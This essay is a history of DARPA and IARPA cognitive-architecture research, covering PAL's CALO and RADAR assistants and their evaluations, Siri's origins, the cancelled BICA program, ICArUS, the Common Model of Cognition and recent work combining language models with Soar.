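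The two teams always overlapped. Carnegie Mellon was one of SRI's subcontractors on CALO, and SRI later took over leadership of RADAR, with Carnegie Mellon as a partner.

DARPA at first expected the wider initiative to keep growing, and in February 2005 it forecast that its cognitive computing budget would rise from $149.8 million that year to $309.2 million in 2011. By February 2008 its forecast for 2011 was $134.4 million. Part of the reduction came from moving the more mature parts of PAL into a different budget category, but DARPA was also cutting related programs. PAL itself received $39.2 million in fiscal year 2007 and $34.1 million in 2008. DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2011) attributes part of the decrease in the 2012 budget request to the program's completion.

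### A week of learning

Every year both assistants had to pass a go/no-go test to keep their funding. The test measured how much the whole system's performance improved after a week in which it could learn. A high score alone was not enough, because the teams could have achieved one by having programmers write in the knowledge beforehand, as TacAir-Soar's developers did.

DARPA also required that learning happen "in the wild", through ordinary use. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of room sizes. It counted as learning if RADAR worked out that it needed the capacity of a particular room and asked the user, who looked it up and typed it in, but not if somebody copied the specifications of every building on campus into RADAR at once.

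When a test measures improvement, a team can increase the gain by giving its assistant less knowledge at the start, and it is penalised for building in useful knowledge. Brachman, Gunning and Burke remember the tests as "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", though they also say the pressure produced new insights. RADAR's evaluators guarded against this weakness in measuring improvement by also testing people who had only ordinary office software.

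### RADAR and the conference crisis

RADAR treated e-mail as a source of tasks. People who keep a separate to-do list have to read each message at least twice, as Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces*, once to write down the task and again to do it. RADAR read the message first. Freed, Carbonell and colleagues (2008), in *RADAR*, explain what happened when, for example, somebody wrote to ask for a new phone number on a web page:

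1. A classifier identified the message as a request to change a person's details.
2. RADAR ranked the forms that might be needed, with the likeliest at the top.
3. It worked out whose record to change and filled in the new number.
4. The user checked the form, corrected any mistakes and submitted it.

Each correction became a training example for the next request. The designers preferred that RADAR miss a task rather than guess wrongly, because a missed task took the user no longer than it would have without help, while a wrong guess took extra time to repair. Other components rearranged schedules, learned from experts which task to do first, and suggested what to drop when time was short.

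To test all this at once, the evaluators invented a four-day academic conference with more than 130 talks and posters. The participant had to take over from an organiser who had suddenly become unavailable. In the test that Steinfeld and colleagues describe, from the project's second year, the conference had just lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. The inbox held 107 messages, 42 of them irrelevant. English students had written the e-mails and been told to leave in their natural mistakes.

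Participants had two hours to repair the schedule, update the website and write a briefing for the conference chair. They had no connection with the project and could earn up to $20 extra for finishing the main tasks. Outside evaluators devised the scoring and the crisis so that the developers could not prepare RADAR for particular questions. The maximum score was 1, with two-thirds for the schedule and a sixth each for the website and the briefing.

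One group used ordinary software, including Outlook and Excel. Another used RADAR as programmed. A third used a version that had learned from junior members of the team, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In the third year, the evaluators added a group with ordinary software and a human assistant. The table gives each group's average score, with the number of participants in brackets.

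| Tools | Year 2, Steinfeld and colleagues | Year 2, Freed and colleagues | Year 3, Freed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 0.507 (29) | 0.402 (18) | 0.409 (31) |
| Ordinary software and a human assistant | – | – | 0.525 (20) |
| RADAR before learning | 0.534 (34) | 0.509 (18) | 0.534 (42) |
| RADAR after learning | 0.633 (32) | 0.630 (18) | 0.705 (32) |

Learning clearly helped. The two versions of RADAR differed only in what they had learned, and the trained one did better every time, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. According to Freed and colleagues, the gain grew from 0.121 in the second year to 0.171 in the third.

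It is less clear how much of RADAR's advantage over ordinary software came from learning. The two publications give different results for the second year, and Freed and colleagues do not explain why, although the team ran more than one test that year. The trained version scores almost the same in both, but the score for ordinary software differs greatly. On the earlier figures, learning accounts for nearly four-fifths of RADAR's advantage, and the untrained version is barely better than Outlook and Excel. On the later figures, it accounts for a little over half, and careful engineering accounts for the rest.

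The earlier comparison with ordinary software has other problems. Steinfeld and colleagues tested the ordinary-software group in the autumn of 2005 and the RADAR groups the following spring, so the groups may have differed in more than their tools. Steinfeld and colleagues also describe untrained RADAR's small advantage over ordinary software as significant, although a gap of that size could arise by chance nearly 9 per cent of the time.

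RADAR outscored the human assistants, 0.705 to 0.525, but only after it had learned about the simulated campus. Before that, it was about as useful as they were. Among other things, it could learn how many people the rooms held and which of the fictional characters were likely to give up a reservation. Freed and colleagues do not describe any comparable preparation for the human assistants, and a secretary who had worked in the building for a year might have done much better.

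The test also showed that an assistant can direct people's attention to the wrong tasks. In the second year, 56 per cent of people with the untrained version of RADAR wrote the briefing, but only 28 per cent of those with the trained version did. Steinfeld and colleagues suspect that people chose to spend their time differently. RADAR could show them that a task existed but not how much it mattered, and the developers later added components to show a task's importance.

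Second-year participants also found RADAR harder to use than ordinary software. Freed and colleagues reported that in third-year surveys, RADAR users felt more confident and found the tasks easier than people using ordinary software. They thought the biggest remaining unknown was whether people would tolerate a poor assistant while it was still learning. The tests could not answer this because people other than the participants had trained RADAR. A two-hour session also could not show that an assistant would keep improving for months or years, as DARPA had originally asked.

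### CALO's less settled record

CALO was more ambitious. Before a meeting, it collected the documents and e-mails its user would need. During the meeting, it could transcribe the discussion and track what people had agreed to do. It could also suggest the next slide for a presentation or draft the whole presentation, and it could learn a repetitive task from a demonstration. Cheyer and some others on the project used it every day.

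CALO's performance is harder to judge. Brachman, Gunning and Burke describe the yearly tests but give no scores for CALO. In 2008 DARPA told Congress that it had developed and evaluated an assistant that could learn a user's activities, interests and priorities, and use them to prepare briefings and sort e-mail, but it did not report how well the assistant did this. Steinfeld and colleagues write that RADAR, unlike CALO, had people in the loop for both learning and evaluation. They also list CALO's tests among those that involved people, so CALO may have had them in only one of those stages.

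*Evaluating user-adaptive systems* (2009), by SRI researchers, describes how difficult it was to evaluate one part of CALO, an assistant that learned how its user liked to schedule meetings. Measuring this kind of learning requires a lot of data from real use, which researchers can't easily collect until the system works well enough for people to rely on it. A new assistant may also change how people work, so that their old habits are no longer a fair standard of comparison. RADAR's evaluators avoided both difficulties by inventing a conference and giving every participant the same job. This produced clear measurements, but it tested strangers for an afternoon, while the assistant was meant to serve one person for years.

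### What the researchers and the military got

Cheyer credits CALO with publications and code in several branches of machine learning, including work on conditional random fields, a method for labelling the words in a text, and latent Dirichlet allocation, which sorts documents by topic. Both methods were published before DARPA awarded the PAL contracts, so the program may have helped develop them but did not originate them. Within the program, RADAR used a conditional random field to find phone numbers and other details in e-mails that were needed to fill in forms.

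The best-documented military use came from RADAR. Its developers took the component that recognised tasks in e-mail and tried it on two months of trouble reports, more than 6,500 in all, from the Navy's maintenance system for F/A-18 fighters. It scored 0.84 at identifying the kind of work needed and 0.72 at assigning one of five levels of priority, on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and on which 1 is perfect. The Navy soon put the technology into operational use, though it had acquired a good text classifier rather than an assistant that learned its user's ways.

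By 2007, DARPA had tried PAL technology on real data from SKIWeb, an information system at Strategic Command. It then budgeted to move the technology into SKIWeb, the Army's Command Post of the Future, and other systems in the Navy and Air Force. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reported that software such as PAL was expected to reduce the number of senior officers needed to support air tasking orders, which assign missions to aircraft. Brachman, Gunning and Burke list four of the intended military systems but do not report that any headquarters became smaller.

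DARPA began the Command Post of the Future in the 1990s with modules for planning, reasoning, speech and gesture. Officers and engineers revised it together, version by version. The Army eventually received a shared display that let commanders drag information from one another's screens. It no longer included the heavier knowledge-based components, speech or gesture. DARPA took up speech and gesture again in PAL.

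### What Siri took from CALO

PAL's most famous descendant was Siri, a commercial assistant for the newly released iPhone. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI invested its own money in the assistant, and in 2007 it spun off a company, also called Siri, to sell it. Apple bought the company in 2010, a few weeks after Siri appeared as a free app, and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in 2011.

The clearest link between CALO and Siri is Cheyer, who co-founded the company. He had spent years trying to make many researchers' components work as one assistant, and had used the result himself. That experience led him to build simpler versions, including CALO Express, for Microsoft Office users, and Active Ontologies, a toolkit that let developers assemble an assistant by dragging components into place. An ontology is a structured description of a subject, such as restaurants with their locations,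 cuisines and free tables. In an active ontology, each part of the description also contains instructions for handling it, so the structure that describes a restaurant booking can also interpret a request for one.

Cheyer says that Active Ontologies became Siri's technical foundation. He does not say that Siri used CALO's machinery for learning in the wild, which was what DARPA had paid for and tested every year. Nor does he say that it used CALO's tools for following meetings or IRIS, the special desktop through which people worked with CALO, though he hints at a link between the names (Siri is IRIS spelled backwards). Brachman, Gunning and Burke acknowledge that the capabilities developed under PAL "went well beyond its commercial realization". CALO's architect brought to Siri what he had learned about integration and a lightweight framework he had built partly because the full system was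 too heavy to distribute widely.

It is therefore misleading to write, as the same three authors do in their summary, that PAL "produced Apple's Siri", because SRI and later Apple still had to turn the framework into a product. Cheyer goes further, saying that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA's sustained vision and leadership. He was well placed to know how CALO contributed to Siri, but not whether somebody else would have built a phone assistant anyway. His tribute is a sidebar in the 2020 article, alongside one from Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team that won DARPA's 2005 race for driverless cars. The two tributes open in the same way, and both contain the sentence "It is hard to overstate DARPA's contributions."

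## Why did DARPA stop its program for brain-based architectures after one phase?

DARPA had left the choice of architecture to PAL's contractors. In 2005 the same office began Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), a program focused on the architecture itself. DARPA planned to have teams spend about a year designing artificial minds modelled on the human mind, then fund four or five years of building and testing. It ended the program after paying for the designs and declined to say why.

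### What DARPA wanted

DARPA began its call for proposals by crediting traditional AI with many achievements, but judged that it had "fallen short of the grand vision of integrated, versatile, intelligent systems". The agency wanted to try cognitive psychology and neuroscience instead. Its long-term aim was software that could "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations". Both quotations come from the part of the call that Allbright (2005) copied to a mailing list in *DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program*.

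Psychologists designing an architecture start from what people do and look for mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour, as Anderson did with ACT-R, while neuroscientists start from the parts of the brain and try to work out what each one computes. DARPA invited both kinds of design and hoped to build models that combined them.

The range of situations was very wide. DARPA attached a list of about 400 human brain functions, from imprinting and learning tastes to frustration and creativity. The blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009) reasonably asks how many of these anyone could have put into one model.

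People in the program also disagreed about its purpose. Three of them spoke to Neurology Reviews in 2006 for *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*. Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado, who led one team, said the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". Mark Gluck of Rutgers University (not the Gluck of the AMBR project) wanted systems that could replace soldiers in many battlefield situations. David Gunning, who managed BICA for DARPA, said it was not meant to create general systems that think like humans. He wanted software that was highly skilled at particular jobs and could use what it had learned in similar ones. This goal was much more modest than the one in DARPA's call for proposals.

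DARPA's director, Tony Tether, thought hardware had improved enough to try again, as Kahn had thought in 1983 and Brachman in 2002. He said in an interview quoted in *Why was Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) scrapped?* (2007) that computers would soon have circuits as dense as a monkey's brain, and that "what we're missing is the architecture."

### Three ways to design a mind

The first phase began in October 2005 and cost $9.5 million, about a third of what DARPA had announced for the first phase of PAL. Eight teams took part, with members from at least fifteen universities and companies. Some teams extended their existing models, and others built new ones.

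George Mason University's team built its design around the idea of a self. *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (DeJong, Samsonovich and Ascoli, 2008), the team's final report, argues that a system can develop as people do only if it attributes each experience either to itself at some moment or to another person. The team's system stores knowledge as schemas, templates for things like objects, spatial relations and traffic rules. When it uses a schema, it puts a copy into a "mental state", a bundle of beliefs and intentions that belong to one point of view. The state called I-Now contains what the agent thinks now, I-Past what it thought earlier, and Boss-Now what it believes its boss is thinking.

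DeJong and colleagues work through an example in which the boss gets out of the agent's car after a tour of a virtual city. The boss tells it to go home and fill the tank, and mentions taking a train:

1. The agent creates Boss-Now to hold what the boss has said, and then imagines what the boss will want next, which includes getting to the station.
2. It has a built-in goal of keeping the boss happy, so it thinks of offering a lift, which nobody has asked for.
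3. It also needs somewhere to fill the tank. It associates filling a tank with a petrol pump, and a pump with a petrol station, and it remembers seeing only one in the city.
4. It arranges these steps into a plan and offers the lift. The boss prefers to walk, so the agent drops that part of the plan and says goodbye.

The agent finds relevant memories using a "cognitive map" that places related ideas close together. The team showed that software could build such a map from dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms. The map's main dimension ran from good to bad, the second from calming to exciting, and the third from free to constrained. The pattern was similar in three languages.

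The map is the best-supported part of the design. The team offered the conversation with the boss as an illustration of how the agent should work, not as a test result. They did build a prototype of the main components and sent DARPA films of it running. But the design covered only higher-level thinking, and somebody else would have had to supply the senses and the means of movement.

O'Reilly's group started with the brain and had spent 15 years modelling three of its regions separately. Its model of the posterior cortex could recognise 100 everyday objects at different sizes and angles, and its model of the hippocampus could remember particular events. Its model of the prefrontal cortex could do tasks such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which a person must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when the rule changes. For BICA, the group began joining the three models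 into one architecture.

Richard Granger, then at the University of California, Irvine, worked at a finer scale. He and his colleagues studied individual brain circuits and derived the procedure each one seemed to carry out. They hoped these procedures were the brain's "instruction set", the basic steps that make up all its more complicated operations.

The three designs were hard to compare because each team had started with a different part of the problem. George Mason's agent could reason about its boss's wishes but could not see the boss. O'Reilly's models could recognise objects but had no comparable account of other people's minds. O'Reilly expected major progress within five to ten years "just by gluing these existing models together" and setting them harder tasks. The experience of connecting the five expert systems of the Pilot's Associate suggests that this might have been harder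 than O'Reilly expected.

### A decathlon for a two-year-old

DARPA's computing office had been looking for a public contest in machine thinking to match the agency's race for driverless cars. Simpson and Twardy recount in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* that the office held a workshop in January 2005 and commissioned a report on why earlier proposals had failed. According to the report, a good test should be easy to measure, require several abilities at once, and not reward tricks or brute-force computation.

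Shane Mueller, a psychologist at Klein Associates, helped design the tests for BICA and described them in a 2008 conference paper, *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, was far too hard for the systems of the time. Mueller and his colleagues made their tests easier by using a two-year-old as the standard instead of an adult, and by requiring at first only that the agent could do each task. Later, it would also have to show the same broad patterns of success and error as people.

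The program planned three kinds of test. Complex "challenge scenarios" would require the whole system to work together. "Biovalidity" assessments would check how closely its computations resembled the brain's, so that a team could not just label the parts of a standard AI program after brain regions. The cognitive decathlon fell between these two and, despite its name, had more than twenty events. The agent would have either a robot body or a simulated one in a realistic virtual world. The table lists some of the events.

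| Event | What the agent has to do | What people typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Visit every target light in a room | Take a route about 5 per cent longer than the shortest |
| Hidden target | Search around the room's obstacles for one light | Search efficiently, but sometimes check a place twice |
| Changing odds | Learn which places usually hide the light | Explore again when the usual places stop working |
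| Recognition memory | Say whether it has seen an arrangement of objects in this room | Do better on arrangements they studied for longer |
| Aimed movement | Move a hand to a target | Take longer if the target is small or far away |

Other events tested whether the agent could learn the names of objects, copy an instructor's hand movements, or achieve the same goal as an instructor whose controls it could not see. To pass, a single agent would have had to do all of this and learn much of it rather than have it programmed in. Mueller describes a good result for each event but does not set an overall pass mark.

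Mueller thought the travelling-salesman event especially suited brain-based systems. A program that tries every possible order must check about 3.6 million orders for ten targets and more than a trillion for fifteen, while the time people take grows only in proportion to the number of targets. But an ordinary program can also find a good route quickly if it does not have to guarantee the best one. Success in this event would therefore not have shown that an agent worked like a brain, which is presumably one reason the designers also wanted the biovalidity tests.

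Simpson and Twardy compared the decathlon with a theory that divides human intelligence into ten broad abilities. They found that it included little or nothing on reading and writing, arithmetic, reaction time or reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The first two omissions seem fair in a test for a two-year-old. But some of the events look too hard for a toddler, so the standard was less simple than it sounded. Simpson and Twardy also pointed out that understanding the instructions might be harder for a machine than doing the task.

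DeJong and colleagues wanted quite different tests, in which poor eyesight or clumsy hands would not hide an agent's ability to think. In one, a player tries to leave a maze by one of two exits while a guard behind a glass wall moves to block the way. In some rounds, without warning, the player's own reflection replaces the guard. The reflection looks identical to the guard and copies the player's every move, so the player can't trick it, but it won't stop the player from leaving. The player has to work out from the figure's behaviour whether it is the guard or the reflection. In a preliminary study, most students managed this within 10 to 20 rounds. A system with no senses could attempt this test, but it would have failed the decathlon's first event, telling whether two objects were the same.

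### How the program ended

DARPA would not explain why it stopped the program. Gunning had hoped to invite proposals for the second phase in the autumn of 2006, but in March 2007 *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* summarised a newspaper report that DARPA had "quietly killed" the program. Neuroscientists who had taken part said, "All we know is it's dead". In August 2007, Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* described the second phase as under way, but only as a search for proposals, and the program had apparently already ended. Mueller, who had worked on the program, confirms that DARPA did not fund the later phases. Mueller's 2010 blog post, *The Cognitive Decathlon*, describes the cancellation as sad and perhaps inevitable, but gives no reason for it.

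The usual explanation is that DARPA found the second phase, which would have cost $50 million to $100 million, too ambitious. The March 2007 item presented this as speculation. Wikipedia, which seems to have drawn on that item, said DARPA had "reportedly" cancelled the phase for this reason. The 2009 blog post quoted Wikipedia and added that the whole idea had clearly been unfeasible. The explanation is hearsay that people repeated with increasing certainty, without adding a source inside DARPA.

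Gunning could probably explain why DARPA stopped BICA, since he stayed at the agency until 2008. His 2020 history with Brachman and Burke, in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, covers PAL at length but doesn't mention BICA, even in the list of Gunning's programs at the end of the article.

The hearsay could still be right. After a year of work, the teams had designs at several levels of detail and no agreed way to combine them, and they faced a test that required vision, movement, memory and language in a single agent. A manager who had already begun to play down the goal of human-like intelligence might well have hesitated to spend up to ten times as much on the next phase.

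A budget cut is another possible reason. The cover sheet of the George Mason report lists its grant under the same part of DARPA's budget that paid for PAL. In September 2006, just before Gunning hoped to invite proposals, Congress agreed to cut $30 million from the request for "Integrated Cognitive Systems", the category that included PAL, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA)'s *Compromise Reached on FY 07 Defense Approps; Cognitive Computing Suffers Cut* (2006). CRA had reported earlier that a Senate committee proposed cutting $60 million. BICA's second phase would have cost roughly $10 million to $25 million a year, so a $30 million cut could have left too little money for it.

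But this too is a guess, and lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because even after the cut cognitive computing was due to receive about 10.6 per cent more than the year before. If money was short, DARPA chose to spend it on learning rather than on brain-like design. Its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2008) shows $15.7 million in 2007 for software that learned complicated jobs by watching experts. It shows another $5.3 million for Bootstrapped Learning, a program in which computers would learn difficult ideas step by step from a curriculum, as people do. BICA had also aimed to build agents that people could teach, but Bootstrapped Learning did not require them to resemble a brain.

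The office also changed directors when Brachman left in 2005, the year BICA began. Schwartz's arrival in 1987 had hurt the office's AI research, but there is no evidence that Brachman's departure did the same to BICA.

### The community that kept the name

BICA became the name of a research community, which held a symposium under that name in 2008 and further meetings in 2009 and 2010. Alexei Samsonovich, who wrote the George Mason report with two others, edited a journal issue of selected papers from these meetings. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2008 symposium paper in which O'Reilly joined Anderson and Christian Lebiere, two of the main developers of ACT-R, to present an architecture called SAL. A leading psychological modeller and a leading brain modeller were now working on one design, the kind of combination DARPA had wanted.

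Part of the decathlon also survived in PEBL, Mueller's software for running psychology experiments. He rebuilt many of the events there and described them in *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon*. Both people and AI agents could in principle take the tests, but the program that would have supplied the agents had ended.

### ICArUS and the study of bias

The intelligence agencies took up a narrower version of the idea. They had modelled their research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), on DARPA, and in April 2010 it invited proposals for ICArUS, a program on "sensemaking". IARPA's *ICArUS* defines sensemaking as finding patterns in data and inferring their causes, even when the data are sparse and unreliable. An analyst does this when trying to decide which group was responsible for a few scattered incidents on a map.

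IARPA chose three main contractors: HRL Laboratories (formerly Hughes Research Laboratories), which had taken part in BICA; Lockheed Martin; and BBN, which had run the AMBR experiments. The Register's *CIA's DARPA working on human-brain-mimicking tech* (2011) reported that BBN's award was worth $3 million. Each team had to deliver a working model, organised like the human brain, that could do map-based tasks in a simulated environment.

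ICArUS covered one kind of reasoning and one kind of task, whereas BICA had started with 400 functions of the brain. IARPA also wanted the models to reproduce human mistakes. For example, an analyst might decide early on that one group is behind a series of attacks and then give too little weight to contrary evidence. A model that made the same error could help the agency test which new methods of analysis reduced the bias.

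IARPA assumed that a model closer to the brain's biology would predict people's judgements more accurately. A convincing test would have to compare the brain-based models with simpler ones on tasks new to both because, as with AMBR, a good fit to human data would not have been enough. IARPA's account of the program includes neither the models' scores nor such a comparison, so it offers no evidence that copying the brain's organisation improved the predictions.

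## What became of the architectures when deep learning took over?

The BICA and ICArUS programs sought designs based on the brain. Deep learning, which changed AI over the following decade, requires much less designing. Programmers build a network of simple numerical units in many layers and train it on examples, adjusting the strengths of its connections until its answers improve. In 2012 such a network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, later learned from written material much of the general knowledge that programmers had been entering into expert systems and architectures one rule at a time.

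### What the agencies paid for

DARPA's main learning program of these years was Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), whose teams it announced in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). On the program's web page, *L2M*, DARPA complained that AI systems could do only what people had programmed and trained them to do, and were a safety hazard in any other situation. Architecture researchers could have made the same complaint. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) defines the goal as learning and retaining many tasks over a system's working life. DARPA had set a similar goal for PAL's assistants in 2003.

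L2M nevertheless mainly funded work on neural networks. A network stores everything it learns in one shared set of connection strengths, so training it on a new task can damage its performance on an old one. Soar largely avoids this problem because chunking adds rules without changing existing ones. But networks could recognise faces and spoken words, which Soar's rules could not, so DARPA had good reason to work on reducing forgetting in networks instead of returning to cognitive architectures.

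Later programs moved back towards mixed designs. DARPA's *Class is in Session* (2023) announced the teams for Environment-driven Conceptual Learning, a program to build agents that keep learning from language and images and help analysts work through documents and video. Another program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, combines deep learning with explicit reasoning over symbols. It funded a team from SRI, Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and West Point to build a shared picture of the battlefield for commanders. This is close to what architecture researchers had always wanted, but West Point's account of the award mentions neither Soar nor ACT-R.

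The Navy still asks for cognitive architectures. The Office of Naval Research lists them first among the research areas of its *Cognitive Science for Human Machine Teaming* program, which seeks "computational architectures that attain human-level intelligence" and systems that can "enhance or replace humans". This aim is more ambitious than anything Susan Chipman promised when ONR was paying for tutors and console design. The program's officer also runs three others, on computational neuroscience, autonomous systems and how people interact with them. ONR lists no budget for the program, so it is hard to tell how much money goes to architectures.

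### Fifteen architectures and one yardstick

DARPA had commissioned a survey of the field from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit centre that advises the Pentagon. *Framework for Assessing AI Systems' Cognitive Architectures* (Rolfe and Haugh, October 2018) summarised it in two pages and stated that research had yet to produce a computer system with the intelligence of a five-year-old.

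The evidence for that judgment was already fifteen years old in 2018. IDA assessed the architectures in 2003 for Ron Brachman's office, and the full report, *Integrated Cognition* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2004), contains almost the same statement about five-year-olds. Soar has since gained reinforcement learning and separate memories for facts and events. The survey is therefore better evidence of what DARPA could have known before it started BICA than of the state of AI in 2018.

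DARPA was then considering a program that would first match the abilities of an inexperienced five-year-old and turn to military problems in its third and fourth years. To measure progress, IDA divided human thinking into six dimensions and arranged the abilities in each roughly from easy to hard.

| Dimension | An easier ability | A harder ability |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of mind | Instinct | Self-consciousness |
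| Unification (combining the parts into behaviour) | Reacting | Creativity |
| Learning | Rote | Exploration and discovery |
| Subjects of reasoning | Time | Purposes and taboos |
| Methods of reasoning | Deduction | Analogy |
| Knowledge | Simple facts | Stories and lessons |

The levels of mind come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. In his example, a woman called Joan is crossing a street on her way to a meeting. She turns her head at a sound by instinct, then sees a car coming fast and responds with a learned reaction. Her planning for the meeting matches the deliberative processes in Brachman's design for IPTO, and her later doubts about having run across on an injured knee match the reflective ones. IDA extended this design at both ends.

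IDA recorded whether each ability belonged to the core of an architecture, had appeared in an extension, or looked possible with more investment, but not how well it worked. An ability that worked once in a demonstration could therefore get the same mark as one that worked every day. The architects supplied the information themselves, with Anderson and Lebiere reporting on ACT-R, and Laird and a colleague at Soar Technology reporting on Soar. Some of the fifteen systems were hardly architectures. One was a program for understanding stories, and another was a set of tools for finding analogies.

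Even on this generous basis, the core abilities of existing systems were mostly the easier ones. Newer systems covered more, but some of their abilities had only been proposed. When an architecture lacked something, programmers had to write it at a low level. Learning mostly refined the knowledge a system had started with. Rolfe and Haugh did think that combining components from several systems could bring significant new abilities. They sketched an architecture to cover the whole framework, but it had 61 functional packages, far more than the five that the Pilot's Associate had had trouble with.

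### The Common Model of Cognition

Laird, Rosenbloom and Lebiere instead looked for what existing architectures shared. In 2017 they published a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition, drawn from Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's later architecture, Sigma.

The model has a central working memory connected to a memory for skills, a memory for facts, and modules for perception and movement. Like Soar and ACT-R, it selects one action per decision cycle, and long sequences of these cycles produce planning and all other behaviour. It represents knowledge as symbols and the relations between them, with attached numbers, such as ACT-R's activation, that affect which items it retrieves or prefers.

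The Common Model is a specification that several architectures satisfy, not a program that can be run. It is useful because a researcher can test a claim about the shared design without first choosing between Soar and ACT-R. Newell had complained that psychologists never had to make their theories fit together, and by the 2010s researchers didn't have to make their architectures fit together either.

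IDA's reviewers found a gap in the Common Model. A 2017 version of *Integrated Cognition* argued that symbols and relations cannot capture the detailed shapes people use when they reason about space. In the Common Model, perception turns signals into symbols, and nothing beyond that point can handle a picture. Soar has a spatial system between perception and working memory that partly fills this gap, but the Common Model's agreed core left it out. Laird describes an agent that uses this system to imagine the word "WOW", turn the image upside down and recognise "MOM".

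The three researchers who proposed the model have kept adding to it. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2024 proposal, co-written by Richard Granger of BICA, to extend the model to emotion, and proposals from 2025 and 2026 on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It also lists a 2021 article in which the three and several colleagues concluded that brain-imaging data supported the model. They were testing their own theory, so a comparison by outsiders would carry more weight.

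Defence money supported the Common Model, at least indirectly. DARPA had funded most of Soar, and ONR much of ACT-R. Rosenbloom writes in *In Search of Insight* (2025) that from 2008 he had a post at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which the Army had set up. But DARPA had not asked its PAL or BICA contractors for a theory that rival architectures could share. The Common Model came from people who had worked on their systems for decades, through many changes of program.

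### A language model that writes Soar's rules

Writing rules had been the bottleneck since MYCIN, and language models offered a way around it. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules for Soar and tested them in Soar.

They tested the method on water-jug puzzles. In the classic version, a person with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug has to measure out one litre. The quickest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again and top up the large one, which leaves one litre behind. The system tackles a puzzle as follows:

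1. It looks up relevant material in a library of Soar's syntax, explanations and reusable rules, and adds it to a description of the puzzle in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a complete set of rules for proposing, choosing and carrying out the moves.
3. Soar runs the rules and records each change in working memory, each impasse and the number of decision cycles.
4. A second language model reads this record and advises the first on how to correct the rules or make them faster.
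5. The system stores the best rules so far as examples, and the first model tries again.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with basic hand-written rules, and with a language model given one attempt and one example. Without an example, the models never produced rules that worked. The averages in the last column cover only the puzzles each method solved. The shortest possible solutions average about eight cycles across the full set.

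| Method | Solved, of all 100 puzzles | Solved, of the 30 hardest | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 84% | 47% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20% | 20,344 |
| Qwen, one example | 66% | 47% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with a smaller Gemini model | 86% | 77% | 14 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen | 91% | 87% | 16 |

The feedback from Soar mattered. Removing the second model lowered the success rate by 23 points, more than removing either part of the library did. A smaller Gemini model with this help also did far better than a larger one without it.

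The drop from 27,019 cycles to 14 is less remarkable than it looks, because the hand-written rules were deliberately unoptimised. Jugs of three and five litres allow at most 24 combinations of whole litres, so any program that recorded the states it had visited would find the answer almost at once. The library given to the language model contained examples of Soar solving jug puzzles by looking ahead, but the comparison included no hand-written rules that did this. The hand-written rules solved every puzzle outside the hardest group, while the generated ones missed a few in each group. The language models date from early 2025, so their failure without an example is a poor guide to what current models can do.

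Some of the money for this work came from the Chinese military. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge support from China's National University of Defense Technology, where the first author works, as well as the National Natural Science Foundation of China, Hunan province and a national association for science. They suggest uses such as mission planning and target allocation, much as DARPA's program managers might have done in the 1990s.

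Other groups are working on the same bottleneck. *NL2CA* (2025) translates people's descriptions of their own experience into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements that use words such as "always" and "until", and then into production rules. Its developers tried out the rules in driving simulations. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) tests how well language models translate cognitive models for the two architectures.

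### A language model that Soar has to check

In NL2GenSym, the language model does most of the reasoning and Soar checks its output. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) instead puts Soar in control, using the example of a robot that works as a private chef in someone's kitchen. Lindes belongs to the Center for Integrated Cognition, a research group that Laird co-directs.

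Suppose a robot's owner says, "Put the knife in the silverware drawer." The robot's Soar agent cannot parse free English reliably, so it uses a language model to turn the sentence into symbols it can process, matched to the objects it can see. The model's output might specify the bread knife and the top drawer. Soar then checks this against its own knowledge. Its working memory records that the owner just used the paring knife, and its memory for facts records that the silverware is in the second drawer. Soar can reject the model's output or ask the owner to confirm it before the robot moves anything. Once Soar learns which drawer the owner means, it can store that fact so it doesn't have to ask again.

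But Soar can check an answer only against the knowledge it already has. On its first day in the kitchen, the robot has no record of where anything is, so it would accept a wrong but plausible answer unless it looked in the drawer or asked. The check improves as the agent gains experience, so it is weakest at the start, when the agent most needs advice.

The design is also mostly a plan. Lindes and Skiker ran a simple ChatGPT experiment on each of three language problems. They wrote that the robot project, which uses a simulated kitchen, had so far done little to connect a language model to the agent.

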